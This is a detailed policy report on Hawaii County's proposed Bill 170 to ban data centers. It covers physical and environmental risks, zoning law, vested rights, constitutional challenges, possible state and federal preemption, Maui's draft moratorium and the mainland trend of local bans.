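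Strong earthquakes threaten the whole island. A magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck off the Kona coast in 2006, and a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck Puna in 2018. Engineers can protect computers from shaking, as they do at data centers in California and Japan. Damage to roads, power lines or the harbor might cause a longer disruption, since replacement equipment would have to arrive by sea or air.

In dry West Hawaii, wildfire is a more frequent danger. Waikōloa Village has too few escape routes, which is a strong objection to adding 700 homes but a weaker one to building a data center with a small staff. The center's power lines and fuel tanks would still need protection from fire.

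### Noise, diesel and evidence from the mainland

Air cooling saves water but needs more fans, which can make a data center louder. Hawaii's noise rules allow up to 70 decibels at the property line in industrial and agricultural areas, but only 45 decibels at night in residential ones. Sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Noise that measured 70 decibels at 100 feet would fall to 45 at about 1,800 feet, or a third of a mile, with no walls or hills in between. Barriers and slower fans can shorten that distance.

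Backup generators are loud too, but they normally run only for tests and outages. A 20 MW center would burn roughly 34,000 gallons of diesel in a day on backup power, so a two-day reserve would require storing nearly 70,000 gallons. A spill could reach groundwater through porous lava. The generators would also produce more exhaust if the utility relied on them to relieve the grid during long power shortages.

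Some of the mainland evidence on air pollution is weaker than it sounds. Bloomberg Government's *Birmingham Vote on Data Center Pause Highlights Search for Rules* cites a city official who said the worst large data centers had reduced air quality, lowered property values and raised energy bills. The official was describing other sites, and the article gives no measurements of these harms.

In Memphis, Tennessee, residents feared that turbines powering an xAI data center would worsen the air in an area that already had a high cancer risk. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* reports that a community organization began its own monitoring and that the NAACP sued the company. The residents' fears were reasonable, but they don't show how much harm, if any, the turbines caused.

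The Memphis case would be most relevant to the Big Island if a developer ran turbines or diesel generators every day because the grid had no spare power. A center that used its generators only in emergencies would pollute far less. The island has no large data center to measure, so every estimate of noise, exhaust or water use there is a projection.

### The county's general plan

Hawaii County's general plan guides land use decisions for about 20 years, and use permits must be consistent with it. According to Hoodline's AI-assisted article *Big Island Showdown as Council Shoves 2045 Land Plan Past Fiery Crowd* (2026), the draft that passed first reading in May includes a net-zero carbon goal and steps to concentrate growth in urban centers and preserve farmland and watersheds. A planning commission could cite those goals against a large data center that ran on oil or took over farmland.

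It is unclear whether the plan mentions data centers specifically. According to Citizen Portal's automated summary of the October 2025 meeting, council members supported adding language to anticipate emerging technologies and the infrastructure they need, which suggests the economy chapter did not yet cover them adequately. The council was also considering a 71-page substitute by Council Member Ashley Kierkiewicz, which planners and many testifiers criticized for removing maps and technical requirements.

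A line about data centers in the general plan would help the county defend a refusal, but it would not replace Bill 170, because plan approval on MCX land doesn't depend on the general plan's goals.

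## Whether a county may ban a use that nobody has proposed

At the July hearing, Kimball told the committee that zoning codes across the country treat unlisted uses as unpermitted, and that the practice had survived a challenge in federal court. Big Island Video News quoted the remark without a case name. The most likely case is *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty*, the 1926 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld zoning.

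Ambler Realty owned 68 acres in Euclid, a suburb of Cleveland, and hoped to sell them for industry. The village put part of the land in zones that excluded industry, which the company said cut its value from about $10,000 an acre to $2,500. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the village. Centre County's *Zoning Validity Challenges Handbook* (2024), from Pennsylvania, explains the ruling as accepting zoning as a legitimate use of the police power (a government's general authority to protect health, safety and welfare), provided the rules bring some benefit. After *Euclid*, a landowner challenging a zoning rule has to show that it is clearly arbitrary and has no substantial relation to those goals, and courts defer to the local legislature if the point is fairly debatable.

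Kimball was therefore right about zoning in general. But *Euclid* was about where in the village industry could go, and the Court did not decide whether a local government can exclude a lawful business from its whole territory. That depends mostly on state law, which varies from state to state.

The *Euclid* test doesn't require a pending application. Zoning codes routinely exclude uses that nobody has asked for, and Section 25-4-4 excludes any use missing from a district's list of permitted uses. The county needs only a plausible public reason, and it has at least two good ones in the island's small grid and Kona's limited water supply. The council would still be wise to write those reasons into the bill, because the published parts of the July purpose clause explain the new definitions but don't mention any harm.

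### The county's authority

A county has only the zoning power its state gives it. When Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year moratorium in May 2026, a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally can't zone. The commissioners rescinded the moratorium two weeks later, and the developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. E&E News' *Texas county lifts data center ban after lawsuit* reported that the county's top elected official still considered the pause helpful. In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney declared a 12-month moratorium invalid, so a $5 billion project could again go to a vote, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*.

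Hawaii's counties are in a much stronger position. Section 46-4 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, *County zoning*, lets them decide where industry may operate and designate uses for which buildings "may not be used." It also requires courts to interpret these powers liberally in the county's favor. The Hawaii Supreme Court defers to zoning ordinances because it treats them as legislative acts.

The same section bars counties from prohibiting some uses, such as licensed group homes with up to eight residents. Data centers aren't among those uses, so a developer would struggle to argue that state law protects them.

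The power to ban data centers belongs to the county council. Hawaii's Supreme Court has ruled that voters can't zone land by initiative, so residents could not put their own ban on the ballot if the council failed to pass one.

### How a developer gains a vested right

A vested right protects a project from a later change in the rules. The leading Hawaii case is the Hawaii Supreme Court's *County of Kauai v. Pacific Standard Life Insurance* (1982), which concerned a resort at Nukolii on Kauai. The sequence of events decided the case:

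- **February 1979:** The county council rezoned 25 acres of shoreline land for 150 condominiums and a 350-room hotel. A month later, opponents began circulating a petition to repeal the rezoning.
- **January 30, 1980:** The county clerk certified the petition. The council then had to repeal the rezoning or send it to the voters, and it chose a vote.
- **April 9, 1980:** The planning commission approved a coastal permit for the resort.
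- **August 5, 1980:** The county issued building permits for the condominiums.
- **November 3, 1980:** The county issued the hotel's building permit.
- **November 4, 1980:** Voters repealed the rezoning, 10,794 to 5,618.

The developers spent about $3.5 million between the August permits and the vote. A lower court let them finish the resort, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision and told the lower court to order the permits revoked.

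Under the court's rule, a developer first needs an official assurance that the project can go ahead. This comes from the "final discretionary action," the last approval that officials are free to refuse. A building permit usually doesn't qualify, because staff must issue it if the plans comply with the rules and with earlier approvals. The developer must then spend a substantial amount in good faith, relying on that assurance.

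The Nukolii developers failed at the first step because, once the clerk had certified the petition, the voters held the final decision and the planning commission's approval no longer counted as an assurance. The developers had spent $158,798 on planning and design before the certification. The court accepted that this spending was reasonable, but it did not protect them because it came before any final approval.

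The court viewed the millions spent later as a gamble. The construction lender had reserved the right to cancel its loan if the repeal passed, and the state real estate commission had warned condominium buyers about the vote.

Hawaii's rule falls between Washington's and California's, which the court contrasted with it. In Washington, a developer's rights vest at the permit application, while in California a developer needs at least a valid building permit for them to vest.

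### The same project with four different dates

Suppose a company applies on March 1 to build a 50 MW data center on MCX land, and the planning director accepts that it is a data processing facility. The director approves the plans on April 10. By September 1, the company has spent $20 million on site work and equipment. The table shows what would probably happen if a ban took effect at different times.

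| Ban takes effect | What the company has by then | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Land and early designs | The ban applies |
| March 20 | A pending application | The ban applies, and design costs don't count |
| April 15 | Approval, but almost no spending since | The ban probably applies |
| September 1 | Approval and $20 million spent in reliance on it | The company can probably finish |

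This assumes that plan approval is the last discretionary step. That is likely for an inland site, because the director must classify the use and can impose conditions. A site near the shore would also need a coastal permit like the one at Nukolii.

The legal reason to act early is that a developer can get a project approved before the council passes a ban. The director has about 45 days to decide an application, while Bill 170 was still a proposal 141 days after its first hearing. A developer who filed in July could have had approval by late August and been building through the autumn.

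It is less clear whether the pending bill would have weakened that developer's claim. The Nukolii developers knew that voters would make the final decision on a fixed date. In an earlier case, *Life of the Land v. City Council* (1980), the court protected a Honolulu condominium even though stricter zoning was on the way. But Honolulu's council had approved that project itself. In Hawaii County, a single appointed official could approve a data center while the council was working to prohibit it. A court could reasonably follow either case.

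Two mainland disputes show how much a project's stage matters. In Lordstown, Ohio, a developer submitted a draft site plan for four data center buildings in October 2025 and learned the next day that a ban was pending. The village adopted the ban two weeks later, then replaced it with a moratorium. On October 20, 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the village did not have to review the plan, because the developer had not completed the steps required to apply for a zoning permit, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026).

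In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer says it spent more than $11 million on a 750 MW project after the county issued a permit confirming that the use was allowed "by right." WilmerHale reports that the developer has sued to invalidate the county's moratorium. If the developer's account is accurate, its case is much stronger than the Lordstown developer's.

A county that waits may also end up relying on emergency powers, which require more evidence. A judge struck down a freeze on data centers in Imperial County, California, because the county had not shown a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). The county said it was working on a new moratorium. Bill 170 is an ordinary ordinance that went through public hearings, so the council doesn't need to prove an emergency. None of these rulings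 decided whether a local government may permanently ban data centers.

### A taking without compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. A zoning rule can be a taking if it leaves the owner with no economically worthwhile use of the land. A less severe rule can also be a taking, depending on how much the owner loses, how far the rule interferes with what the owner reasonably expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took.

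An MCX landowner would have a weak claim against Bill 170. The district would keep every use on its list, even if one became narrower. The owner might lose the chance to sell to an AI company at a very high price, but in the Nukolii case the Hawaii Supreme Court rejected the argument that losing a hoped-for development is enough to support a claim. The developers in that case had bought farmland and could still use it as farmland.

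The court also sided with a county in a 2017 case about an oceanfront lot in Makena. The owners wanted to build a house on the lot, where the county had once planned a park. Environment Hawaii's *Supreme Court Rejects Takings Claim Of Landowner Against Maui County* (2017) describes the ruling as affirming the counties' right to regulate coastal development.

A takings claim would be far stronger if a company had final approval and had spent heavily on construction. No application was on file in July, so the county faced little risk of such a claim.

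An owner who sues must also be clear about what it has lost. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's suit over a data center moratorium partly because the developer was inconsistent about the kind of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the developer can refile.

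### Unequal treatment and vague wording

The equal protection clause lets a government treat businesses differently if it has a rational reason. A developer could argue that Bill 170 bans data centers while allowing data processing facilities that do similar work, or large resorts that also use a lot of power. The county could answer that a 50 MW data center uses far more electricity than either, and that difference would normally satisfy the clause.

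The exemption for public institutions is harder to justify on those grounds, because a 5 MW university center puts the same load on the grid as a 5 MW private one. The county would need a different reason, such as the public value of research. Courts usually accept such reasons in disputes over business regulation.

A vagueness challenge rests on due process, which requires a law to give fair notice of what it prohibits and to limit officials' discretion in enforcing it. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business rules than in criminal laws, partly because a company can ask officials what a rule means before it builds. A company whose project clearly meets a definition also can't win by arguing that the definition might be unclear for someone else's project. A hyperscale developer would therefore have little chance of persuading a court to strike down "industrial-scale" as vague.

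A local company with a 2 MW project would have a much better case, especially if the director rejected its center after allowing a similar one. Its vagueness and unequal treatment claims would then support each other, and they are the constitutional claims most likely to succeed against the July definition. But a judge might avoid the constitutional question by reading the unclear term in the landowner's favor. The company could then build, and the ban would survive with a narrower definition than the council may have wanted. A numerical threshold in the definition would remove most of this risk.

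### Burdens on interstate commerce

Under a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause, the US Constitution limits local rules that discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce far more than their local benefits justify. Bill 170 would treat a Honolulu company and a California company alike, and its local benefits are substantial, so a challenge on this ground would probably fail.

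The council could weaken its legal position if it tried to help local businesses by exempting data centers that mainly serve island residents. The exemption would favor local customers over everyone else, which the dormant commerce clause is meant to prevent, even if it might seem fair because those residents would share the costs. A limit based on electricity use would be safer.

WilmerHale expects developers to try other legal theories, including claims under the First Amendment and the Federal Power Act. A Federal Power Act claim would be especially weak on the Big Island, because the act gives federal regulators authority over electricity transmission between states, and the island has no such transmission.

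### Pennsylvania's rule against excluding lawful uses

Bill 170 would be hard to defend in Pennsylvania. In *Exton Quarries, Inc. v. Zoning Board of Adjustment* (1967), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered a township of about 5,000 people that had banned quarrying throughout its 14 square miles. The court agreed that state law let the township ban selected uses but held this ban unconstitutional. It reasoned that excluding a legitimate business from a whole municipality requires a stronger link to public welfare than confining it to one district, because neighboring towns might also exclude the business and could leave it with no practical place to operate.

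Pennsylvania's default rule is also the reverse of Hawaii County's. Pennsylvania officials can't deny a permit for a business merely because the zoning ordinance doesn't address it, according to Duquesne Law's *PA Moves to Restrict Data Centers in Push to Balance Growth*. The Pennsylvania Municipal League's *Uniformity vs. Authority* (2026) concludes that a municipality "likely cannot entirely ban data centers."

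A Pennsylvania town whose ban is struck down can end up worse off than if it had never passed one. Meyer and Kohut explain in *Data Centers and Gas-Fired Power Plants*, written for the environmental group PennFuture, that a developer who proves a town unlawfully excluded a use can generally build it at the developer's chosen site, even in a residential district. They recommend that towns choose suitable locations before a developer does.

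A Pennsylvania town can gain up to six months to fix its ordinance by declaring it invalid, but only if no developer has already filed a challenge, and only once every three years. A bill that passed the state House on June 24, 2026, would let towns pause data center applications for up to six months without declaring their ordinances invalid, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Pa. House passes Friel bill to create ‘pause button’ on data center*. The bill then went to the state Senate. Adopting an ordinance doesn't prevent a challenge. In August, developers went to court against one that Granville Township had recently passed, The Sentinel's *Developers issue challenge to data center ordinance* (2026) reported.

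The Pennsylvania rule has limits. In the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *In re* (2022), a township had zoned land for billboards, but a state highway rule made them impossible to build there. The court held that the township had not excluded billboards, because the obstacle came from the state.

Other states are more willing to accept local bans. The *Exton* opinion cites a 1949 New Jersey decision that let a borough prohibit all heavy industry. Hawaii's courts don't appear to have adopted Pennsylvania's rule, and the instruction in section 46-4 to interpret county powers liberally makes it less likely that they will.

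If a Hawaii court did apply the stricter test, the island's isolation would help both sides. A developer could point out that the ban covers more than 4,000 square miles and leaves no neighboring town to build in. The county could show that its small grid makes a large data center much riskier than it would be in most Pennsylvania townships. Allowing centers below a clear size limit would also help the county, because the ban would no longer exclude the whole industry.

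### What the state could override

The Hawaii legislature can take the decision away from the county. County charters control much of local government, but Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Title 6. County Organization* notes that the legislature keeps the authority to reallocate powers by general law. It has already done this for medical cannabis in Section 46-4, which bars counties from prohibiting licensed dispensaries and production centers on land otherwise zoned for agriculture, manufacturing or retail. A similar provision for data centers would override most of Bill 170.

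Lawmakers could also protect local bans. In March 2026, South Dakota passed a law that prevents the state from overriding local limits on data center construction, according to Thompson and Richesin (2026). Hawaii's legislature had done neither as of December 5, 2026.

State-owned land is a more immediate gap. In a 1986 opinion, the attorney general concluded that state land's immunity from county zoning extended to a private nonprofit leasing some of it for a park project in the public interest. A data center company leasing land at NELHA's technology park could try the same argument. It would have a harder time, because selling computing to private customers is less obviously a public purpose than a park, and courts don't have to follow an attorney general's opinion. But if the argument succeeded, the ban wouldn't apply to the site with the island's best cooling water.

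### What the federal government could override

A county generally can't apply its zoning to federal facilities, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. The military could build its own data center on federal land at the Army's Pōhakuloa Training Area, in the middle of the island, even if Bill 170 passed. A private company that leased federal land to serve its own customers would have a weaker claim to be exempt from county zoning.

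That possibility became more realistic in July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The order directs agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centers, including those that need more than 100 MW, and to look for suitable federal sites, including military land. It doesn't cancel county zoning on private land. A second order, from December 2025, called for a national AI law that would override many state rules but leave state laws on data center infrastructure mostly alone.

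In Congress, the best-known proposal would add to local bans instead of overriding them. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical House bill in June. The legislation would stop new data centers nationwide until Congress passed AI safeguards, and it calls for letting communities approve or reject projects. Thompson and Richesin thought its broad reach and vague plan suggested "theatrics." Neither bill has become law, and both will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

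As of December 5, 2026, no federal statute appears to override county zoning for a data center on private land.

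## Why places with no large data centers are banning them

Hawaii County is one of several hundred local governments that acted against data centers in 2026. Many were responding to a particular project that residents disliked, but others, like Hawaii County, had no application to respond to.

A ban removes data centers from the land uses a place allows, with no end date. A moratorium stops approvals for a set time, usually while officials write rules. A council can also turn down a single project, for example by refusing to rezone its land, but that leaves the rules unchanged for the next developer. News reports often count bans and moratoriums together, which makes permanent bans seem far more common than they are.

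### How many places have acted

By the best recent count, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had a moratorium or ban on data centers on October 7 (Scripps News, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). That is a little over 1 percent of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports that local governments passed 173 moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025.

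Other counts from 2026 range from 69 to 632, partly because they cover different months and partly because they measure different things:

- **April:** Deseret News (2026) cited a tracker that listed 69 places with active moratoriums and four with permanent bans. Most of the restrictions were to last 6 to 12 months.
- **April:** Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* (2026) listed 222 measures, 148 of them in force. It used AI research agents to collect about 4,400 documents. The total also includes moratoriums on solar farms, wind farms, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining.
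- **June:** Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, the vast majority from 2026.
- **August:** The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) considered that an undercount.
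- **August:** Stan (2026), in *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in*, counted more than 500 towns and counties that "block or restrict" data centers, a looser category.
- **September:** Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, counted 632 places. The figure comes from GatherGov, a company that searches the meeting records of thousands of local governments. That method can catch small towns that other trackers miss, but the company also has a commercial interest in showing how much there is to track.

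Only 4 of the 73 measures on the list Deseret News cited were permanent bans. In August, *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) also described most local measures as pauses. In September, Woodford County became the first place in Kentucky with a permanent ban, according to *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026). If Bill 170 passes, Hawaii County will be one of fairly few places with a permanent ban.

None of these counts separates places that acted before any proposal from places that were fighting one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), from a firm that tracks political risks to the industry, gives examples of early action but no total. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months. Independence County, Arkansas, had no proposal but was worried about its water supply. It adopted a moratorium that runs through 2031, which is long enough to be close to a ban in practice.

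Some of the firm's other examples had a project nearby. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, acted after developers approached towns around it. A place with no proposal of its own may therefore have a developer one town away, a much more immediate threat than anyone has identified on the Big Island.

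### Maui's proposed moratorium

Maui County, which covers Maui, Molokai and Lanai, is the closest case to Hawaii County's. On November 25, 2026, its council voted 9-0 to adopt Resolution 26-193, which sends a draft moratorium bill to the planning commissions for the three islands. The council can't vote on the moratorium itself until the bill returns with the commissions' recommendations.

Council Member Keani Rawlins-Fernandez, who introduced the resolution, originally proposed a one-year pause. Council Member Tamara Paltin asked whether that was enough time, because the permanent standards for data centers would also have to go through all three commissions. Rawlins-Fernandez had hoped to finish within a year but didn't oppose two, and the council lengthened the pause before voting, Maui Now reported.

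The pause would bar county agencies from approving the construction, expansion or operation of a data center. The draft defines a hyperscale data center as one that can use 50 MW or more. Rawlins-Fernandez wanted to lower that figure to 20 MW and to count sites that aren't next to each other as one data center. Council Chair Alice Lee thought those changes were too substantial to discuss in the time available, so the commissions will receive them as suggestions.

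#### What prompted it

Rawlins-Fernandez told the council that nobody had proposed a data center in Maui County, and pointed to "fierce battles" over projects on the mainland. Several people who testified linked the moratorium to a military facility under construction in Kihei, on Maui, which the Space Force calls the Secure Integration Support Laboratory. Everyone who spoke on the resolution supported it.

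Sources disagree on whether the Kihei building is a data center. Nolan called it one and reported that the military would use it to operate its proposed Haleakalā telescopes remotely. According to Maui Now's *Construction underway on Kīhei Space Force facility* (2026), the military says the building will not function as a commercial data center and will use about as much power and water as an ordinary office. It will bring together staff who now work in four leased locations.

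That could well be true, but residents cannot check it. A 2022 environmental assessment predicted lower energy and water use overall but gave no total for water, according to Tom Cook, the council member for South Maui. Nolan also reported that the project received exemptions from the county's usual oversight.

The moratorium would not affect this building. Construction began in late 2024 and should finish in early 2027, the draft exempts permits already in effect, and a county generally can't apply its zoning to federal facilities. The building seems to have influenced the bill politically, by showing residents that a computing project could be well under way before most of them had heard of it.

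Hina Kneubuhl of the community group Protect Haleakalā ʻOhana testified that the county code chapter governing the Maui Research and Technology Park, where the military is building, leaves a "gaping hole" for a large data center. A private developer might use that gap, so the moratorium could still matter there.

#### How it differs from Bill 170

| | Maui County's draft | Hawaii County's Bill 170, July draft |
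|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Stops county approvals | Keeps data centers off the lists of permitted uses |
| Length | Two years | No end date |
| Definition of size | Hyperscale means 50 MW or more; 20 MW suggested | "Industrial-scale," with no number |
| Complete applications already on file | Exempt | No exemption in the published wording |
| Existing data centers | Maintenance allowed if it doesn't add computing capacity, water use or electrical load | May continue, with limits on expansion |

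Unlike Bill 170, Maui's bill would expire, but it could be stricter while in effect. It would stop approvals for data centers in general, and Maui Now doesn't describe an exception for those below the hyperscale threshold. A small local operator might have to wait two years to expand.

Maui's draft has a more generous exemption for pending applications than Hawaii's rule on vested rights, under which an application alone wouldn't protect a developer from a new ban. The draft would protect any developer who files a complete application before the ordinance takes effect, and three commissions will spend months reviewing the bill first. The council could remove most of the risk that developers will file during the review to avoid the ban by exempting only applications filed before November 25.

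Without further council action, data centers would become possible again in Maui after two years wherever the county code otherwise allows them, while Hawaii County's ban would remain in place if Bill 170 is adopted.

### Kauai and Honolulu

Kauai and Honolulu had not proposed any data center regulations as of October 7, according to Cozloff. Some of the zoning codes in the other three counties permit data storage and processing facilities, so a developer there might be able to make the argument that Bill 170 is meant to block.

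There are signs of interest on Kauai, but no known bill. D'Attaray listed Felicia Cowden, a Kauai council member, among the subjects of the October article on the Big Island's ban.

Honolulu would have a harder decision than the other counties, because a ban there would affect commercial data centers that already have customers and employees. Honolulu could still set a size limit that exempted those businesses.

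### Mainland places with and without a project

#### New York

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium in July 2026, a one-year halt on new hyperscale data centers (WBUR, *Battle over AI data centers heats up*, 2026). The legislature had earlier passed a one-year pause on projects over 20 MW while the state reviewed their environmental impact (CRE Daily, *Fourteen States Debate Data Center Bans Amid Local Pushback*).

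New York had active proposals, including one from a developer who wanted to build a 300 MW data center on 120 acres in the town of Lysander, near Syracuse. Its power demand would be more than one and a half times the Big Island's peak load. More than 350 residents attended the May meeting where the town board unanimously approved a six-month moratorium, according to Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). The town of Perth had adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2025, when its supervisor cited energy use and a desire to keep local control.

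#### Monterey Park, California

Monterey Park, a city just east of Los Angeles, voted in June to ban data centers. It was also responding to a specific project, a large data center that a developer had proposed for one of the city's business parks. The ban is permanent, like the one in Bill 170, but residents there were worried about a known site.

#### Maine

The Maine bill that Governor Janet Mills vetoed in April would have imposed only a temporary ban. Mills objected that it made no exception for a locally supported project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

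An actual proposal can turn residents against data centers, as in Lysander, but it can also give a town a specific reason to want one, as in Jay. On the Big Island, nobody has offered to reuse a closed industrial site or said how many jobs a data center would bring, so the council has heard from people who fear a project but not from anyone who expects to gain from one.

#### Bulloch County, Georgia

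Bulloch, a mostly rural county west of Savannah, is the mainland case most like Hawaii County's. It adopted a 90-day moratorium in February 2026. On May 5, commissioners extended it to December 31, then voted 5-0 to begin amending the zoning ordinance to ban data centers outright. The Statesboro Herald's *Commissioners extend both moratoriums, step toward outright ban on data centers* (2026) describes how the meeting moved from the first vote to the second.

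Chairman David Bennett had asked for the original moratorium because the county had no rules ready if a developer arrived. He told the meeting more than once that the county had no proposal and had not discussed one with anybody. After about six months of research, he didn't think data centers were "the boogeyman that they're made out to be on social media."

Commissioner Toby Conner wanted to "put the flat 'no' on this" instead of adopting another pause, and the audience applauded. Frank Bedell, one of his two challengers in the Republican primary two weeks later, had just spoken against data centers at the same meeting.

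The county attorney said the zoning ordinance had no provision specifically for data centers but did have a section on cryptocurrency operations, which are similar. Zoning amendments in the county usually take two to three months. It is unclear whether the commissioners finished this one.

### Testing the explanations

#### Old zoning codes

Zoning codes that predate large data centers are a problem. Bommarito attributes the surge in early 2026 to projects reaching communities that had no rules for them. The codes in Bulloch County and Hawaii County pose a similar problem because each covers an older kind of computing business that a data center resembles.

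An outdated code is a good reason for a county to change it, but it doesn't explain why the county would choose a ban. Bulloch County had already posted a draft ordinance to regulate data centers when its commissioners began working on a ban. Instead of banning data centers, Hawaii County could fix its definition of a data processing facility and then allow them under strict conditions.

#### Fear of a rush of applications

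Governments also worry that developers will file applications before new rules take effect. Arizona lawmakers voted in June to pause tax incentives for new data centers for three years, and the state received 113 applications for developments in the weeks before the pause began, according to Hahne (2026) in *Cities are adopting new data center standards as public opposition grows*. The measure concerned tax breaks, not permission to build, but it shows how quickly developers can respond to a deadline.

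The mayor of Boise, Idaho, announced a moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 6, and the council approved it on November 10 with immediate effect. The city had no applications to build one, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

Hawaii's counties have moved much more slowly. Bill 170 was still a proposal more than four months after its first hearing, and Maui chose a process that could take just as long. If either council had expected an application within weeks, it would probably have looked for a faster way to act. Their pace suggests that they are guarding against a remote possibility.

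#### Distrust

People don't always believe officials who say nobody has proposed a data center. At the Bulloch County meeting, a resident described seeing a map of where one would go, and Bennett repeated that there was no project. Developers have contributed to this distrust by asking officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Data Center Watch lists these agreements and undisclosed terms among the reasons for growing scrutiny.

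The same complaint appears in *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), which used a language model to classify Reddit posts about data centers. The study found four groups of arguments against them, the largest about the use of scarce resources. It also found concerns about secrecy and suggested limiting confidentiality when a deal affects local resources or taxes. Reddit users aren't representative of the public, so the study is better evidence of what opponents argue than of how many people agree with them.

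In Hawaii, the military's silence about water use in Kihei fits this explanation well, as do the unexplained permit inquiries that Hawaii County's planning director mentioned in July.

#### Copied wording and organized campaigns

National groups are trying to spread these measures. In July 2026, Local Progress, a network of progressive local officials, published *No Buildout For Billionaires*, a policy guide for local officials, including those in places that "do not yet have a data center." It adapted the guide from an AI Now Institute toolkit that includes sample language. Bommarito's project also offers a model ordinance.

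These materials make a ban easier to write, but they can't explain how the movement started. Bulloch County adopted its moratorium five months before the Local Progress guide. Kimball raised concerns about data centers in October 2025 and credited the wording of Bill 170 to the National Association of Counties, which doesn't endorse bans. Maui's draft defines its terms differently from Bill 170, so neither county appears to have copied the other.

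Nothing in the public record of the hearings in Hawaii suggests a foreign campaign, and local testimony about water and Haleakalā can be explained without one. President Trump has called opposition to data centers a "China PR thing," but experts called that exaggerated in a PolitiFact article linked in Data Center Watch's briefing.

#### Polls and the 2026 elections

Opposition to data centers is popular nationally. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), an alert to developers from the law firm McGuireWoods, cites polls in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their communities. Opinion on the Big Island could differ, but nothing in the July testimony suggests that residents are more welcoming.

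In 2026, voters supported tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by November 4, Greenwood reported, using figures from the election site Ballotpedia. They either approved new restrictions or rejected proposals that would have encouraged development. These results somewhat overstate opposition, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. But 46 out of 47 would be very unusual if opinion were close.

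The evidence that data centers decided larger races is weaker. Khanna (2026) noted in *The great data centre slowdown has begun* that Democrats won governors' races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to pause or restrain data centers. Those candidates could have won for other reasons. Before the election, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently determined who won.

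Bill 170 had its first hearing four months before the November election, so the results can't be why Kimball introduced it. They may have helped Maui's resolution, which passed three weeks after the election with no votes against it.

#### Low political cost

Banning an industry that a county doesn't have offends very few local people, because there is no workforce to protest, no company that pays a large share of local taxes and no landowner with a sale about to close. The votes by Maui's council (9-0) and Bulloch County's commissioners (5-0) fit this explanation.

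Memphis, where an xAI data center already operates, was much more divided. Its council rejected an 18-month moratorium in a 6-6 tie and then passed a 135-day pause by 7-5. Arizona has more than 180 data centers operating or in development, and Phoenix Mayor Kate Gallego has called for better standards instead of a ban.

Still, a local industry doesn't always prevent a moratorium. DeKalb County, Georgia, which has attracted large projects, adopted one. With 70 percent of the public opposed, acting against a new data center carries little political risk almost everywhere, and the least in places like the Big Island.

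#### Slow state governments

Local officials have also acted because states haven't. Moratorium bills had appeared in at least 15 states by August, according to McGuireWoods. But *As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026) found in June that state bills were struggling to pass while local measures were succeeding. California's local governments passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans between June and late October, which *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (CalMatters, 2026) linked to state regulations that had not kept up.

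This explanation fits Hawaii well, but it supports a temporary ban better than a permanent one. A county that is waiting for state rules could adopt a moratorium, then decide what to do once those rules exist.

The evidence suggests that these places are banning large data centers both out of real concern about resources and because bans are very easy politically. Officials could start with outdated codes, and fights over data centers on the mainland prompted them to act in 2026. Organized campaigns probably explain how quickly the measures spread better than they explain why residents support them.

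### The case against early bans

#### Tax revenue and jobs

Bennett made the main economic argument in Bulloch County, which was that a $40 billion data center on 150 acres could pay enough property tax for the county to lower rates for everyone else. Much of a modern data center's value is in its computers, and Georgia counties can tax business equipment as well as land and buildings.

The argument is much weaker in Hawaii, where counties tax real property but not business equipment. If a 20 MW center's building cost $200 million and the county taxed it at 1 percent, the county would collect $2 million a year, about 0.2 percent of its roughly $1 billion budget. The servers inside could be worth several times as much as the building, but the county would collect no property tax on them.

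The state would collect more tax revenue from a large data center than the county would, because Hawaii's general excise and use taxes apply to much of what a business buys. A ban would therefore mostly reduce state revenue, while the Big Island would bear the effects on its grid and water if a data center were built.

Bedell told the Bulloch commissioners that data centers bring "few long-term local jobs," and that is generally right, because a building full of servers needs far fewer people than a factory of the same size. Construction is a better jobs argument, since building a large center can employ hundreds of workers for a year or more. On the Big Island, some of them would have to come from elsewhere and find housing.

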